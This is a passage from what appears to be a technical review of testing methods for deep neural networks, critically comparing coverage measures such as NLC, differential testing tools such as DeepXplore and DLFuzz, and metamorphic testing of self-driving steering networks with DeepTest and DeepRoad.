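Yuan and colleagues could not test NLC against a known correct value, because nobody knows how much of a network's behaviour a suite covers. Instead, they built three suites whose order they thought was obvious: 10,000 different photographs should score higher than 100,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs, which should score higher than 10,000 such copies. On ResNet50, a CIFAR-10 network, these suites raised NLC above its value for the training data by 1.03, 0.47 and 0.05 respectively. NLC also gave the expected order on two other image networks, the larger ImageNet dataset and a network that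 classifies film reviews. Most of the older measures scored the suite with the most images highest, which supports the suspicion that they largely measure size.

In a second experiment, adversarial examples raised NLC more than ordinary test images did. Boundary coverage, strong activation coverage and DSA-based coverage also passed this test. To find out what these measures were responding to, Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images adversarially, but too weakly to change the network's answers. They expected these images to score lower than the full set of 10,000 test images. Only NLC scored them lower in every case.

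NLC also guided a fuzzer, which repeatedly blurred, rotated or otherwise altered images and kept an altered image only if NLC rose. ResNet50 misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images it produced. When the fuzzer kept every altered image, the network misclassified 4,730 of 10,000. When guided by neuron coverage, the fuzzer produced only 1,817 images, of which the network misclassified 1,063. The images produced with NLC also scored better on two automatic measures of how natural they look.

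### Is NLC a coverage criterion?

Statement coverage never falls when testers add a test, does not depend on the order of the tests, and cannot exceed 100%. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that any coverage criterion needs these three properties and that NLC has none of them. Two of the five authors, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had also helped to devise surprise adequacy.

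Monotonicity requires that adding tests to a suite never lowers its coverage. Variance violates this rule. In Kim, Humbatova and colleagues' example, two tests give a neuron the activations +10 and −10. The mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with activations +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.

Covariance can make this problem worse. In the two-neuron layer above, adding inputs with the activations (1, 3) and (3, 1) leaves both variances at 1 but lowers the covariance to 0, so NLC falls from 1 to 0.5. It falls even though the added inputs exercise two new combinations of neurons, which the clown example in the discussion of neuron coverage showed that tests need to do.

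Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, so they update NLC only when an input raises it. This keeps the score from falling but makes it depend on the order of the tests. If the tester runs +10 and −10 first, the score is 100, and the program discards +5 and −5 because they would lower it. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it only to 62.5.

To measure the effect of order, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet 20 times and calculated NLC for three networks on each. The lowest value was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and between 7.46% and 10.42% below it on ImageNet. These differences are much smaller than in the constructed example. They would hardly affect a comparison between two very different suites, but they could reverse the ranking of two similar ones.

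NLC also has no upper limit, so testers cannot use it to measure what share of the work is done. Yuan and colleagues chose not to set one. They argue that coverage of a network is not simply analogous to coverage of a program, and advise developers to raise NLC as far as they can. They treat a variance that stays level or tends to fall as a rough sign that testers have explored nearly all of the behaviour and can stop. But in the example with +5 and −5, the variance falls because the new tests lie between the old ones, and nothing shows that the network handles those inputs correctly.

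However, a measure with an upper limit does not always help testers decide when to stop. Neuron coverage has all three properties, yet a few inputs can bring it to 100%. Surprise coverage has them only because the tester picks the bound and the buckets. The three properties make a percentage well defined, but whether it is meaningful depends on what the measure counts. Yuan and colleagues' criticism of the older measures on that point still stands.

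Kim, Humbatova and colleagues attribute NLC's difficulties to two of the eight requirements, that a measure should use continuous outputs and that it should have no settings. Thresholds and buckets are crude, but once a test has reached a bucket, that bucket stays covered whatever tests are added later. The researchers think a continuous measure that added tests cannot lower may also be possible, for example one based on the volume of activations that a suite covers. It might be hard to compute and would not yield an intuitive percentage.

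### What the sum leaves out

A covariance matrix records which neurons vary together, but NLC loses much of this information by adding up the absolute values of the entries. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues compare two layers of three neurons, in which every neuron has a variance of 4. In one layer, the second neuron has a covariance of 1 with each of the other two. In the other, only the first and third neurons are related, with a covariance of 2. The absolute values add up to 16 in both cases, so NLC is the same.

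They propose using the determinant of the matrix instead, which measures the volume the activations spread over and accounts for their correlations. The determinants for the two layers are 56 and 48. Using the determinant also fixes the problem in the two-neuron example above, where it rises from 0 to 1 when the new combinations are added.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues acknowledge that the determinant takes longer to compute and does not solve the fundamental problems. For a single neuron it equals the variance, so the score in their example would still fall from 100 to 62.5. The determinant is also zero if one neuron in a layer never changes, or if the suite has no more inputs than the layer has neurons. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, every suite of up to 1,000 images would therefore get the same score.

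Adding up the layers causes a separate problem. In all the networks that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed over 89% of NLC, so the others hardly affected the total. One could defend this because deeper layers represent more meaningful features, but Yuan and colleagues had intended to include every layer. A simple remedy is to report each layer separately, though two suites may then not be clearly ranked if each scores higher on a different layer.

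Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also dispute the rankings of test suites that Yuan and colleagues used as a standard. A suite made up entirely of extreme cases can reveal many errors and still have low coverage, so they see no reason for adversarial examples to score higher than ordinary images. They also don't accept that images with harmless adversarial alterations make a weak suite, since these images lie closer to the point where the network's answer changes. In a small experiment with mutants, such images did slightly better than unaltered ones.

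Their objection to the noisy copies is less convincing. They compared histograms of neuron activations, averaged over each suite, and found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen photographs came very close to the full set of 10,000. But averages from a random sample usually resemble those of the whole, even if the sample lacks most of the variety. Although the result shows that diversity depends on how one measures it, it does not make it plausible that 100 photographs with added noise test a network as broadly as 10,000 different ones.

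Kim, Humbatova and colleagues call the fuzzing experiment properly designed. They agree that NLC can be useful for guiding tools that generate tests, and perhaps for comparing test suites in research, apart from its problem with monotonicity. A fuzzer uses NLC only to decide whether to keep the next image, so the lack of a maximum matters much less there. Yuan and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

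### Covering the inputs instead

All these measures depend on the network's internal activations. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, instead measure how much of the space of possible inputs a test suite covers. Testers of ordinary software can often find the relevant kinds of input in a specification, but no specification lists all the ways people write a 7, so Dola and colleagues learn them from the training data.

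One method uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the other reconstructs the image from that list. The possible lists make up the latent space. *TEASMA* (2023), a study of how to judge whether a test suite is adequate, explains that the method relies on a latent space in which each part corresponds to a feature of the input. For digits, one number might represent slant and another the thickness of the stroke.

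According to the LESS Lab, the group's laboratory, the method rejects invalid inputs, converts the valid ones into lists of features, and measures which combinations of features occur. The last step is combinatorial testing, as in DeepCT, but it uses ranges of feature values instead of active and inactive neurons. Three features with four ranges each give 48 pairwise combinations, and a test suite needs at least 16 images to cover them all.

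Once the autoencoder and the ranges are fixed, this percentage cannot exceed 100%, does not depend on the order of the inputs and cannot fall when testers add more. Noisy copies of one image should raise it only slightly, provided the autoencoder gives them nearly the same features. In her doctoral thesis, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, Dola reports that the measure is more sensitive to the diversity of features than the older measures she compared it with.

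However, the measure depends on a second trained network. If the autoencoder has not learned a feature that matters, such as an unusual way of crossing a 7, the tester will not see that the suite lacks it. *TEASMA* notes that the measure counts only inputs that follow the distribution of the training data, whereas measures based on neurons also count those outside it. This keeps meaningless images from inflating the score, but it also excludes the unfamiliar inputs that surprise adequacy was meant to capture. Because coverage depends only on the inputs, a suite gets the same score for a good digit classifier as for a bad one.

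*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) reversed the process by generating images from chosen combinations in the latent space, including rare ones. According to Dola's thesis, this achieves full coverage by the group's own measure. The result is not very impressive, because the method picks the same combinations that the measure counts, but full coverage here at least has a definite meaning, which is that the suite contains every combination on the list. The tester still has to check whether the network's answers to those images are right.

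## Differential testing: several networks as each other's check

A tool can generate thousands of new images, but somebody then has to decide whether the network classifies them correctly. To avoid this work, Pei and colleagues designed DeepXplore, which applies differential testing, McKeeman's method for compilers, to several networks built for the same task. Good networks agree on most ordinary inputs, so DeepXplore alters inputs until the networks disagree.

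### How DeepXplore alters an image

DeepXplore needs at least two networks, access to their weights, and a set of unlabelled seed inputs. It starts from a seed that all the networks assign to the same class *c*, and randomly picks one network, *j*, to push away from that class. The first part of its objective is

obj₁(*x*) = Σ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ · *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*], summed over all networks *k* except *j*

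where *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is the score between 0 and 1 that network *k* gives to class *c* for the image *x*. The value rises when network *j* becomes less confident of *c* and when the others become more confident. A larger λ₁ puts more weight on lowering *j*'s score.

The second part is the output *f*ₙ(*x*) of a randomly chosen neuron *n* that no test has activated yet. DeepXplore tries to maximise both parts together:

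obj(*x*) = obj₁(*x*) + λ₂ · *f*ₙ(*x*)

To do so, it computes the gradient of this sum with respect to the pixels, adjusts the gradient so that only permitted changes remain, and adds a small multiple of it to the image. If network *j* now disagrees with the others, DeepXplore saves the image, records which neurons it activated and moves on to the next seed. Otherwise it takes another step. It keeps cycling through the seeds until the saved images reach a neuron coverage that the tester chose in advance, regardless of how many disagreements it has found.

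Suppose three networks read an image as a 4, with scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97, and DeepXplore picks the third. Let λ₁ be 1 and λ₂ be 0.1, the values that Pei and colleagues used for digits. If the chosen neuron outputs 0.1, the objective is 0.98 + 0.95 − 0.97 + 0.01 = 0.97. The tester permits only changes in lighting, and the average gradient over all pixels is negative, so DeepXplore darkens every pixel by the same amount. After a few steps, the scores for 4 are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40, the neuron outputs 0.3, and the objective rises to 1.38. The third network now gives 9 a score of 0.55, so it disagrees with the other two, and DeepXplore saves the darker image.

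Pei and colleagues restricted the changes DeepXplore can make in order to keep the inputs realistic. For images, they allowed a change in lighting, one small rectangle that covers part of the picture, or several tiny black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens. For Android apps, DeepXplore may only add entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. It cannot delete entries or change the code, so the app should keep working. In one example, a classifier labelled a malicious app as harmless after DeepXplore added several entries, including one for Bluetooth.

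### Fifteen networks

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets, with 2,000 randomly chosen seeds per run:

| Dataset | Task | Disagreements found for the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | reading handwritten digits | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet | classifying photographs | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Udacity | steering a car | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Contagio/VirusTotal | detecting malicious PDF files | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
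| Drebin | detecting malicious Android apps | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

DeepXplore moves on after the first disagreement, so the maximum was apparently 2,000 per network. It found 24,470 disagreements out of a possible 30,000, taking less than a second for each on average on a laptop. In one, a steering network correctly turned left on the original road image but turned right on a slightly darker version and would have steered into the guardrail.

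The paper calls all of these disagreements erroneous behaviours. It also warns that counting them is a poor way to measure the quality of image tests, because tiny changes to one image that triggers a disagreement can produce many more disagreements with the same cause.

Pei and colleagues then compared DeepXplore's inputs with equal numbers of random test inputs and adversarial examples, with each set 1% of the size of the original test set. On average, DeepXplore covered 34.4% more neurons than the random inputs and 33.2% more than the adversarial examples. Only DeepXplore searched for inactive neurons, so this result mainly confirms that its search works. It does not show that activating the extra neurons exposed any further errors.

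### What the coverage term contributed

The three runs on digits in which Pei and colleagues tested the second part of the objective, the coverage term, deserve a closer look. They set λ₂ to 0 to switch the term off and to 1 to switch it on:

| Run | Average distance from seed, off → on | Neuron coverage, off → on | Disagreements, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 |
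| 2 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 |

The DeepXplore paper calls this sum of pixel changes "diversity", but it only compares each saved image with its own seed. A suite would therefore score highly even if DeepXplore had darkened every image by the same large amount.

This problem is worse here because DeepXplore could only change the lighting in this experiment, which shifts all pixels equally. A digit image has 784 pixels, so the distances in the first run correspond to an average shift of 0.30 per pixel without the coverage term and 0.36 with it. The greater diversity the paper reports is therefore a larger change in brightness.

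The size of the effect is also uncertain. With the coverage term off, the distance varied by 67 between runs, which is more than the term added in any of them. But the distance rose all three times, so the term probably has some effect.

Pei and colleagues believe that disagreements dropped because there were fewer repeats of the same error. That is possible, but they did not sort the disagreements by cause. A simpler explanation is that the coverage term pulls the image in a direction unrelated to disagreement, so DeepXplore has to change the image more and succeeds less often. Their timings fit this explanation, since the average time to the first disagreement on digits rose from 0.19 to 0.26 seconds when they raised λ₂ from 0.5 to 3.

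Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGAN*, ran a more informative experiment of this kind. Their tool does not need the weights of the networks it tests. It uses a generator, a network trained to turn lists of numbers into realistic images, and an evolutionary search that varies those numbers. The search looks for images on which two classifiers disagree and, at the same time, for images that differ from one another. To score variety, the researchers compared the images' features, as extracted by a separate network. These are the results for one pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers:

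| Search goal | Images causing disagreement | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 109,146 | 739 |
| Variety only | 14,538 | 2,656 |
| Both | 80,700 | 2,397 |

With variety added as a goal, the tool found about a quarter fewer disagreements, but the variety score more than tripled. This is better evidence of a worthwhile trade-off than a change in brightness, and the tool achieved it without measuring neuron coverage. It is still unknown whether images that look different also expose different faults.

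### When the networks share a mistake

If all the networks make the same mistake, DeepXplore cannot detect it. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor problem, because people mostly build and train networks independently, which makes a shared mistake unlikely.

The error counts published by Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that different networks' errors are not independent. Two of their digit classifiers, which had different structures but the same training data, misclassified 74 and 50 of the 10,000 test images. If they had shared no errors, they would have disagreed on 124 images, but they disagreed on only 82. Each image that both misclassified lowers the number of disagreements by two if they gave the same wrong answer and by one if they gave different ones, so they must have shared at least 21 errors. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of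 shared errors would have been 74 × 50 / 10,000, or less than one.

The same calculation for two CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same structure and slightly different training data gives at least 377 shared errors, compared with 47 expected by chance. Some of these images may be illegible or wrongly labelled, but networks that learn from similar data still tend to fail on the same images. Differential testing misses these failures when the networks give the same wrong answer.

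Disagreements are also harder to find when the networks are similar. Pei and colleagues trained variants of LeNet-1 and counted the steps DeepXplore needed to make each one disagree with the original. DeepXplore needed about 70 steps on average when the variant differed by one filter per layer, and 616 when it differed by 100 training images. When the variant differed by one training image, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. A low number of disagreements can therefore mean either that the networks are good or that they are alike.

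With three or more networks, a majority vote can suggest which one is wrong. Pei and colleagues used such votes to label generated images for further training, on the assumption that the majority is more likely to be right. But DeepXplore's objective favors images that the other networks keep in the seed's class, so their agreement is not independent evidence. If the changes make a 4 look like a 9, the one network that switches to 9 is right, but the vote marks it as wrong.

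Two networks can disagree about an image without either making a mistake, because some images have no right answer. Aghababaeyan and colleagues asked three people to judge samples of the images that had caused disagreements. The judges accepted 80% to 91% of the digits as valid, depending on the pair of networks, but only 71% and 78% of the CIFAR-10 images for the two pairs they checked. The images they rejected included blends of two digits and shapes that were not digits.

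### One network and a slightly altered input

Several good networks for the same task are not always available. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) therefore compares one network's label for an image with its label for a slightly altered copy. If the two images look the same to a person but get different labels, at least one label is wrong. Guo, Jiang and colleagues call this differential testing, but it uses only one network, so it is closer to metamorphic testing with the relation "the label should stay the same".

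DLFuzz follows the gradient of an objective similar to DeepXplore's:

obj = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄) − *c* + λ · (*n*₁ + … + *n*₁₀)

Here *c* is the score of the original class, *c*₁ to *c*₄ are the scores of the four next most likely classes, and *n*₁ to *n*₁₀ are the outputs of ten neurons that the tool selects to activate. If an altered image raises neuron coverage and stays close to the original, DLFuzz puts it back into the pool and alters it again, so one seed can yield several errors.

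Guo, Jiang and colleagues tested DLFuzz on the same six digit and ImageNet networks as DeepXplore, with 20 seed images for each network. DLFuzz found 135% to 585% more errors, and its changes to the images were about 90% smaller on average. Much of the gap in errors comes from how the tools count them. On LeNet-1, DLFuzz found 47 errors and DeepXplore found 20, but DeepXplore stops at the first disagreement for each seed, so it could not have found more than 20. The smaller changes are a more meaningful advantage, because the method assumes that an altered image keeps its correct label. The researchers looked at all 366 altered images and found none whose content had changed.

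They also tried four ways of choosing which neurons to activate. One picked neurons that earlier tests had activated often, and another picked those activated rarely. These opposite choices raised coverage by similar amounts, so the choice of neurons seems to matter little.

A network that misreads an image and every close copy of it in the same way passes DLFuzz's test. If the network misreads the original but reads a copy correctly, DLFuzz still reports an error. DLFuzz also cannot use the larger changes that DeepXplore allows, because they might change the correct label.

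Later tools have kept the method but alter the inputs in other ways. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Themis*, add effects such as rain or fog to an image and count every changed answer as a fault. They criticise DeepXplore for requiring testers to set an activation threshold by hand, and instead search for alterations that strongly change the neurons' outputs. But the tester still has to decide how heavy the rain can get before people can't read a road sign either.

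### A model and its compressed copy

A disagreement between two networks is easier to interpret when one is supposed to reproduce the other. Engineers often compress a trained network to fit on a phone. They can store its weights with fewer bits (quantisation), remove some of them (pruning), or train a smaller network to imitate it (distillation). If the compressed network gives a different answer from the original, compression has changed the network's behaviour, whichever answer is right.

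An ordinary test set can miss differences between two versions of a network. *TensorFuzz* (2018) reports an experiment in which a digit classifier using 32-bit numbers and its 16-bit copy gave the same answer for every image in the MNIST test set. A fuzzer then searched close to existing images, where the right label was nearly always clear, and found disagreements for 70% of the images it started from.

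Adversarial examples are not a good substitute for this kind of search. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 18 of 10,000 adversarial digits made two versions of a model disagree, probably because a copy inherits most of the original's weaknesses, so an image that misleads one usually misleads both. DFLARE's developers ran that experiment. Their tool finds disagreements between a model and its compressed copy. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) explains that DFLARE favours altered images that increase the difference between the two models' scores or produce new combinations of scores. It uses only the models' outputs, so it doesn't need access to their neurons.

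If a search can find a disagreement between a quantised model and its original near most images, finding one is weak evidence that the quantised model is poor. *DiverGet* (2022) therefore estimates how often the two models' outputs differ under naturally occurring distortions. This helps an engineer choose between two quantised versions, provided the distortions resemble those the model will encounter in use.

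Some disagreements also matter more than others. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) found that most occurred on inputs where the original model was already uncertain. If two classes have scores of 0.49 and 0.48, a small rounding error can reverse their order. Disagreements where the original was highly confident came only from models quantised to 8 bits with TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running networks on small devices. These high-confidence disagreements are worth examining first.

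In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested whether disagreement between copies of a small language model predicts wrong answers. They compared an 8-bit copy with lower-precision copies on multiple-choice questions. Disagreement predicted the 8-bit copy's wrong answers with an AUC of 0.684, while the uncertainty in that copy's own scores gave an AUC of 0.682 without a second model.

A trusted reference network can also help find bad training data. Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 on correct digit labels and another on data in which they had relabelled 30% of the nines as ones. They used DeepXplore to generate images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the training images most similar to these. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. However, the method required a network trained on clean data, which someone who suspects errors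 in their only dataset does not have.

Updates are harder to judge than compressed copies because developers want an update to change some answers. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) proposes running successive versions of a self-driving or similar system on the same inputs to see where behaviour has improved and where it has worsened. Disagreement between versions shows where behaviour changed, but the tester needs another criterion to tell improvements from regressions.

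### Generating and labelling disagreements

Some recent tools for testing classifiers alter images in a latent space to make the results more realistic. Dola and colleagues also used a latent space when they measured coverage of the inputs. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) present LATTE, which encodes a seed image, moves it part of the way towards an image from another class, and decodes the result. LATTE can then check whether one network changes its answer or whether two networks disagree. Duan, Dwyer and Yang tested ten networks on five datasets and report that LATTE exposed more failures than earlier latent-space tools.

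Duan and colleagues interpret such failures more cautiously than Pei and colleagues. They treat a changed answer as a sign that the network is too sensitive, not as definite proof of an error. This caution is justified, because moving an 8 towards a 9 will eventually produce an image that people also hesitate over. The distance moved therefore matters a great deal, and LATTE lets the tester set it. Duan and colleagues measured how far the images' content had drifted from the seeds, but only for the tests with a single network.

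If people do label the disagreements, they can find out which of two classifiers is more accurate without labelling anything else. Where the classifiers agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those inputs cannot affect the difference in accuracy. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) points out that this shortcut can fail for F1, a common score for yes-or-no classifiers:

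F1 = 2 · true positives / (2 · true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Suppose classifier B answers "yes" to ten inputs, and classifier A answers "yes" to the same ten and to ten more. Assume that both are right wherever both say "no". People label the ten disagreements and find that "yes" was right for four of them, so B is more accurate. These labels don't determine which classifier has the higher F1, because that also depends on how many of the ten shared "yes" answers are right. If all ten are right, B has the higher F1, at 0.83 compared with 0.82 for A. If only five are right, A has the higher F1, at 0.62 compared with 0.53 for B.

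The remedy is to also label some of the inputs on which the classifiers agree. In the paper's experiments on existing predictions, the procedure that needed the fewest labels used about 75 on average across all pairs of classifiers, with a tolerance of 0.01, compared with 500 for labelling everything.

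## Metamorphic testing: rules for how outputs should change

Suppose a network that steers a car receives a photograph of a dry road and outputs a steering angle of 4° to the left. A tester may not know the best angle, and there may not be a single best one, since a car can take the same bend in slightly different ways. But rain does not change the shape of the road, so the network should output nearly the same angle for a rainy version of the photograph. An output of 3.5° to the left would pass the test, while 9° to the right would mean that at least one of the two answers is wrong.

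This metamorphic relation replaces the second network used in differential testing. DLFuzz relied on a similar rule, but only for changes too small for a person to notice. Rain visibly changes a picture, so the tester relies on knowledge about roads instead. The tester must also decide how close two outputs have to be to count as "nearly the same", because a steering network rarely outputs exactly the same number for two different images.

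### DeepTest

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to three networks that compute a steering angle from dashboard camera images. The networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, had placed second, third and sixth in a competition held by the online school Udacity.

Their tool alters images in nine ways. It changes the brightness by adding the same number to every pixel, and the contrast by multiplying every pixel by the same number. It can shift, scale, shear or rotate the image to imitate a different camera position. It can also blur the image, or add fog or rain with Photoshop filters.

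DeepTest then uses a greedy search to combine alterations and raise neuron coverage. It applies two randomly chosen alterations to a seed image and checks whether the result activates any neuron that earlier images had not. If so, it keeps the new image, adds it to the pool for further changes, and gives those two alterations priority in later attempts. After a set number of failures, it moves on to the next image.

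The search raised coverage efficiently. In the part of Chauffeur that processes images, 100 seed images activated 46% of the neurons. Adding 7,000 copies with one alteration each raised this to 75%, while the search reached 88% with 254 new images.

To justify using coverage as a guide, Tian and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the number of active neurons and the steering angle. It was 0.78 for Epoch but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. All three were statistically significant, but the last two were negligible in practice. Even a strong correlation would show only that the number of active neurons varies with the steering angle, not that higher coverage reveals more errors.

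### How much deviation to allow

Requiring identical angles would produce countless false alarms. Tian and colleagues therefore based the tolerance on the error that each network already made on unaltered images:

(human angle − network's angle for the altered image)² ≤ λ · MSE

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the network's angles and the human driver's on the original images. The tester chooses λ. A larger value allows more deviation, so DeepTest reports fewer errors:

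| λ | Single alterations | Fog | Rain | Guided combinations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

Tian and colleagues chose λ = 5 and reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours. Because the rule uses squared errors, raising λ from 1 to 5 increases the permitted angle only 2.2-fold, yet it removes nearly 99% of the violations for single alterations. The number of violations for fog depends much less on λ, so at least some of the fog errors are large.

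It's hard to say how many degrees the rule permits. The DeepTest paper lists an MSE of 0.06 for Chauffeur, on a scale where 1 stands for 25°. With λ = 5, the tolerance would be √(5 × 0.06) = 0.55, or 13.7°. However, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) gives 0.058 as Chauffeur's published *root* mean squared error, which looks like the same number before rounding. If DeepTest's 0.06 is a root mean squared error, the MSE would be about 0.0034 and the tolerance only 3.2°. The 25° is also uncertain, since Ul Haq and colleagues took it from DeepTest after finding the unit documented nowhere else.

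Tying the tolerance to a network's own error also favours inaccurate networks. Epoch had twice Rambo's listed error, so the rule allowed it twice the squared deviation. DeepTest reported 393 errors for Epoch and 4,854 for Rambo, but these counts don't show which network performs better in bad weather. Rambo's errors in fog make up 4,112 of the 6,339 total.

DeepTest applies another filter to single alterations, counting violations only for those that barely change the network's average error (by at most 0.03 when λ = 5). This is meant to exclude changes such as large rotations, after which the original steering angle may no longer be right. But it would also exclude a slight change in brightness that made the network fail on most images, which is the kind of weakness a tester wants to find.

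Tian and colleagues checked the errors reported by their own tool by hand and judged 130 of them, or 2%, to be false alarms. The rate was 8% for single alterations and under 1% for fog. They describe this check as subjective and approximate.

The coverage-guided search contributed 820 of the 6,339 errors. The rest came from single alterations or from fog and rain, none of which depended on the search. The search found many errors for the few images it produced (1,339 across the three networks), but it also applied several alterations to the same image. Without a comparison against equally heavy random combinations, it is unclear whether coverage helped. Guo and colleagues still list the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

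In a final experiment, Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch on about two thirds of the foggy and rainy images and tested it on the rest. Its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. But they had split the images from a single recorded drive at random, so many test images probably had near-identical neighbours in the training data, and the improvement may not extend to other roads.

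### DeepRoad

*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) argued that DeepTest's fog and rain were unrealistic. The fog covered the whole image like smoke instead of getting thicker with distance. The rain consisted of lines drawn across a sharp picture, without the wet windscreen and blurred view that real rain causes. According to the paper, such images make it difficult to tell whether the network or the test is at fault.

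DeepRoad generates snowy and rainy road scenes using UNIT, a neural network method that learns from two unpaired collections of images. One collection contains sunny road scenes from Udacity, and the other contains frames from YouTube videos of driving in heavy snow or hard rain. Each collection has its own encoder and generator, but both pairs share one latent space. Two further networks are trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generators towards realistic results. To make a sunny road snowy, DeepRoad compresses the photograph with the sunny encoder and reconstructs it with the snowy generator.

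DeepRoad does not measure coverage, and it needs no human steering angles. It simply compares the network's outputs for the original and the generated image and counts an inconsistency if they differ by more than a fixed angle. Zhang and colleagues tested three Udacity networks:

| Network and weather | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, snow | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
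| Autumn, rain | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur, snow | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Chauffeur, rain | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman, snow | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rwightman, rain | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

For Chauffeur in snow, raising the limit from 10° to 40° removes 87% of the inconsistencies. Autumn's result for rain is strange because the limit makes no difference. In all 5,279 cases, the angle changed by more than 40°, on a scale that covers only 50° from full left to full right.

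Zhang and colleagues suspect that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier images. Another possible explanation is that flicker in the generated rain and snow registers as movement. Autumn first computes how things move from one frame to the next, instead of using the images directly. DeepRoad generates each frame separately, so its rain and snow may flicker in a way that real weather does not. If so, many of Autumn's inconsistencies come from the generator.

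### When the rule or the network is wrong

A metamorphic relation can be false for some inputs. DeepTest shifts images by up to 100 pixels, which can make the car appear in a different part of the lane, where a good driver would steer back towards the middle. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their generator sometimes leaves out objects such as trees or cars. If it removes a parked car that the driver was steering around, the correct angle changes and the relation fails. Testers can reduce this problem by limiting the alterations and checking samples by hand, but this takes some of the human effort the method was meant to save.

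Even when the relation holds, a violation does not show which output is wrong. The two tools also differ in what they compare. Although Tian and colleagues call their rule a metamorphic relation, it compares the output for the altered image with the human driver's angle, not with the network's output for the original. Suppose the human steered at 4° and both tools allow a deviation of 5°:

| The network's mistake | Output, dry | Output, rain | DeepTest | DeepRoad |
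|---|---|---|---|---|
| only in rain | 4° | 12° | reports it | reports it |
| in both | 12° | 12° | reports it | misses it |
| only when dry | 12° | 4° | misses it | reports it |

DeepTest can therefore catch a network that is consistently wrong, but only on images with a recorded correct steering angle. DeepRoad works on any road video, but a network that always steers straight ahead would pass all its tests. This limits the conclusions that can be drawn from its table of inconsistencies. Zhang and colleagues say DeepRoad can measure the robustness of different networks, and Rwightman was the most stable of the three in their results, although it had ranked below the other two in the Udacity competition.

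All of Udacity's training images showed sunny weather, so the networks' failures in a snowstorm are hardly surprising. Zhang and colleagues propose that a car should recognise unfamiliar conditions and hand control back to the driver. They built a check that compares the features of incoming images with those of the training images. At one threshold, it would reject all the real rainy images and 85% of the snowy ones, but also 21% of the sunny ones, which is far too many for everyday use.

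### From single images to a whole drive

A wrong steering angle on one image does not necessarily make a car leave the road. Udacity's camera took 20 images per second, so a car at 30 km/h travels about 42 cm between images. A single 10° error would move it only about 7 cm sideways, and the network could correct this on the next image. An error that lasts for several seconds is much more serious. The counts from DeepTest and DeepRoad do not separate isolated errors from long runs.

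Small errors can also be more dangerous than they look. In a recorded video, the next image always shows the road from where the human driver was. When the network drives, its steering affects what the camera records next. If it steers slightly too far to the left each time, a test on recorded video shows only a series of small errors, while a real car would drift out of its lane.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of test in a driving simulator. They generated 90 scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic, and tested three networks on each. In the recorded test, a network failed if its average error over the whole image sequence was 2.5° or more. In the closed-loop test, where the network steered the simulated car, it failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre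 of the lane. They chose 2.5° because an error of this size takes a car travelling at 30 km/h about a metre off course in 2.7 seconds.

| Network | Failed both | Failed only when driving | Failed only on recorded images | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 36 | 40 | 1 | 13 |
| Chauffeur | 15 | 57 | 0 | 18 |
| Komanda | 23 | 53 | 1 | 13 |

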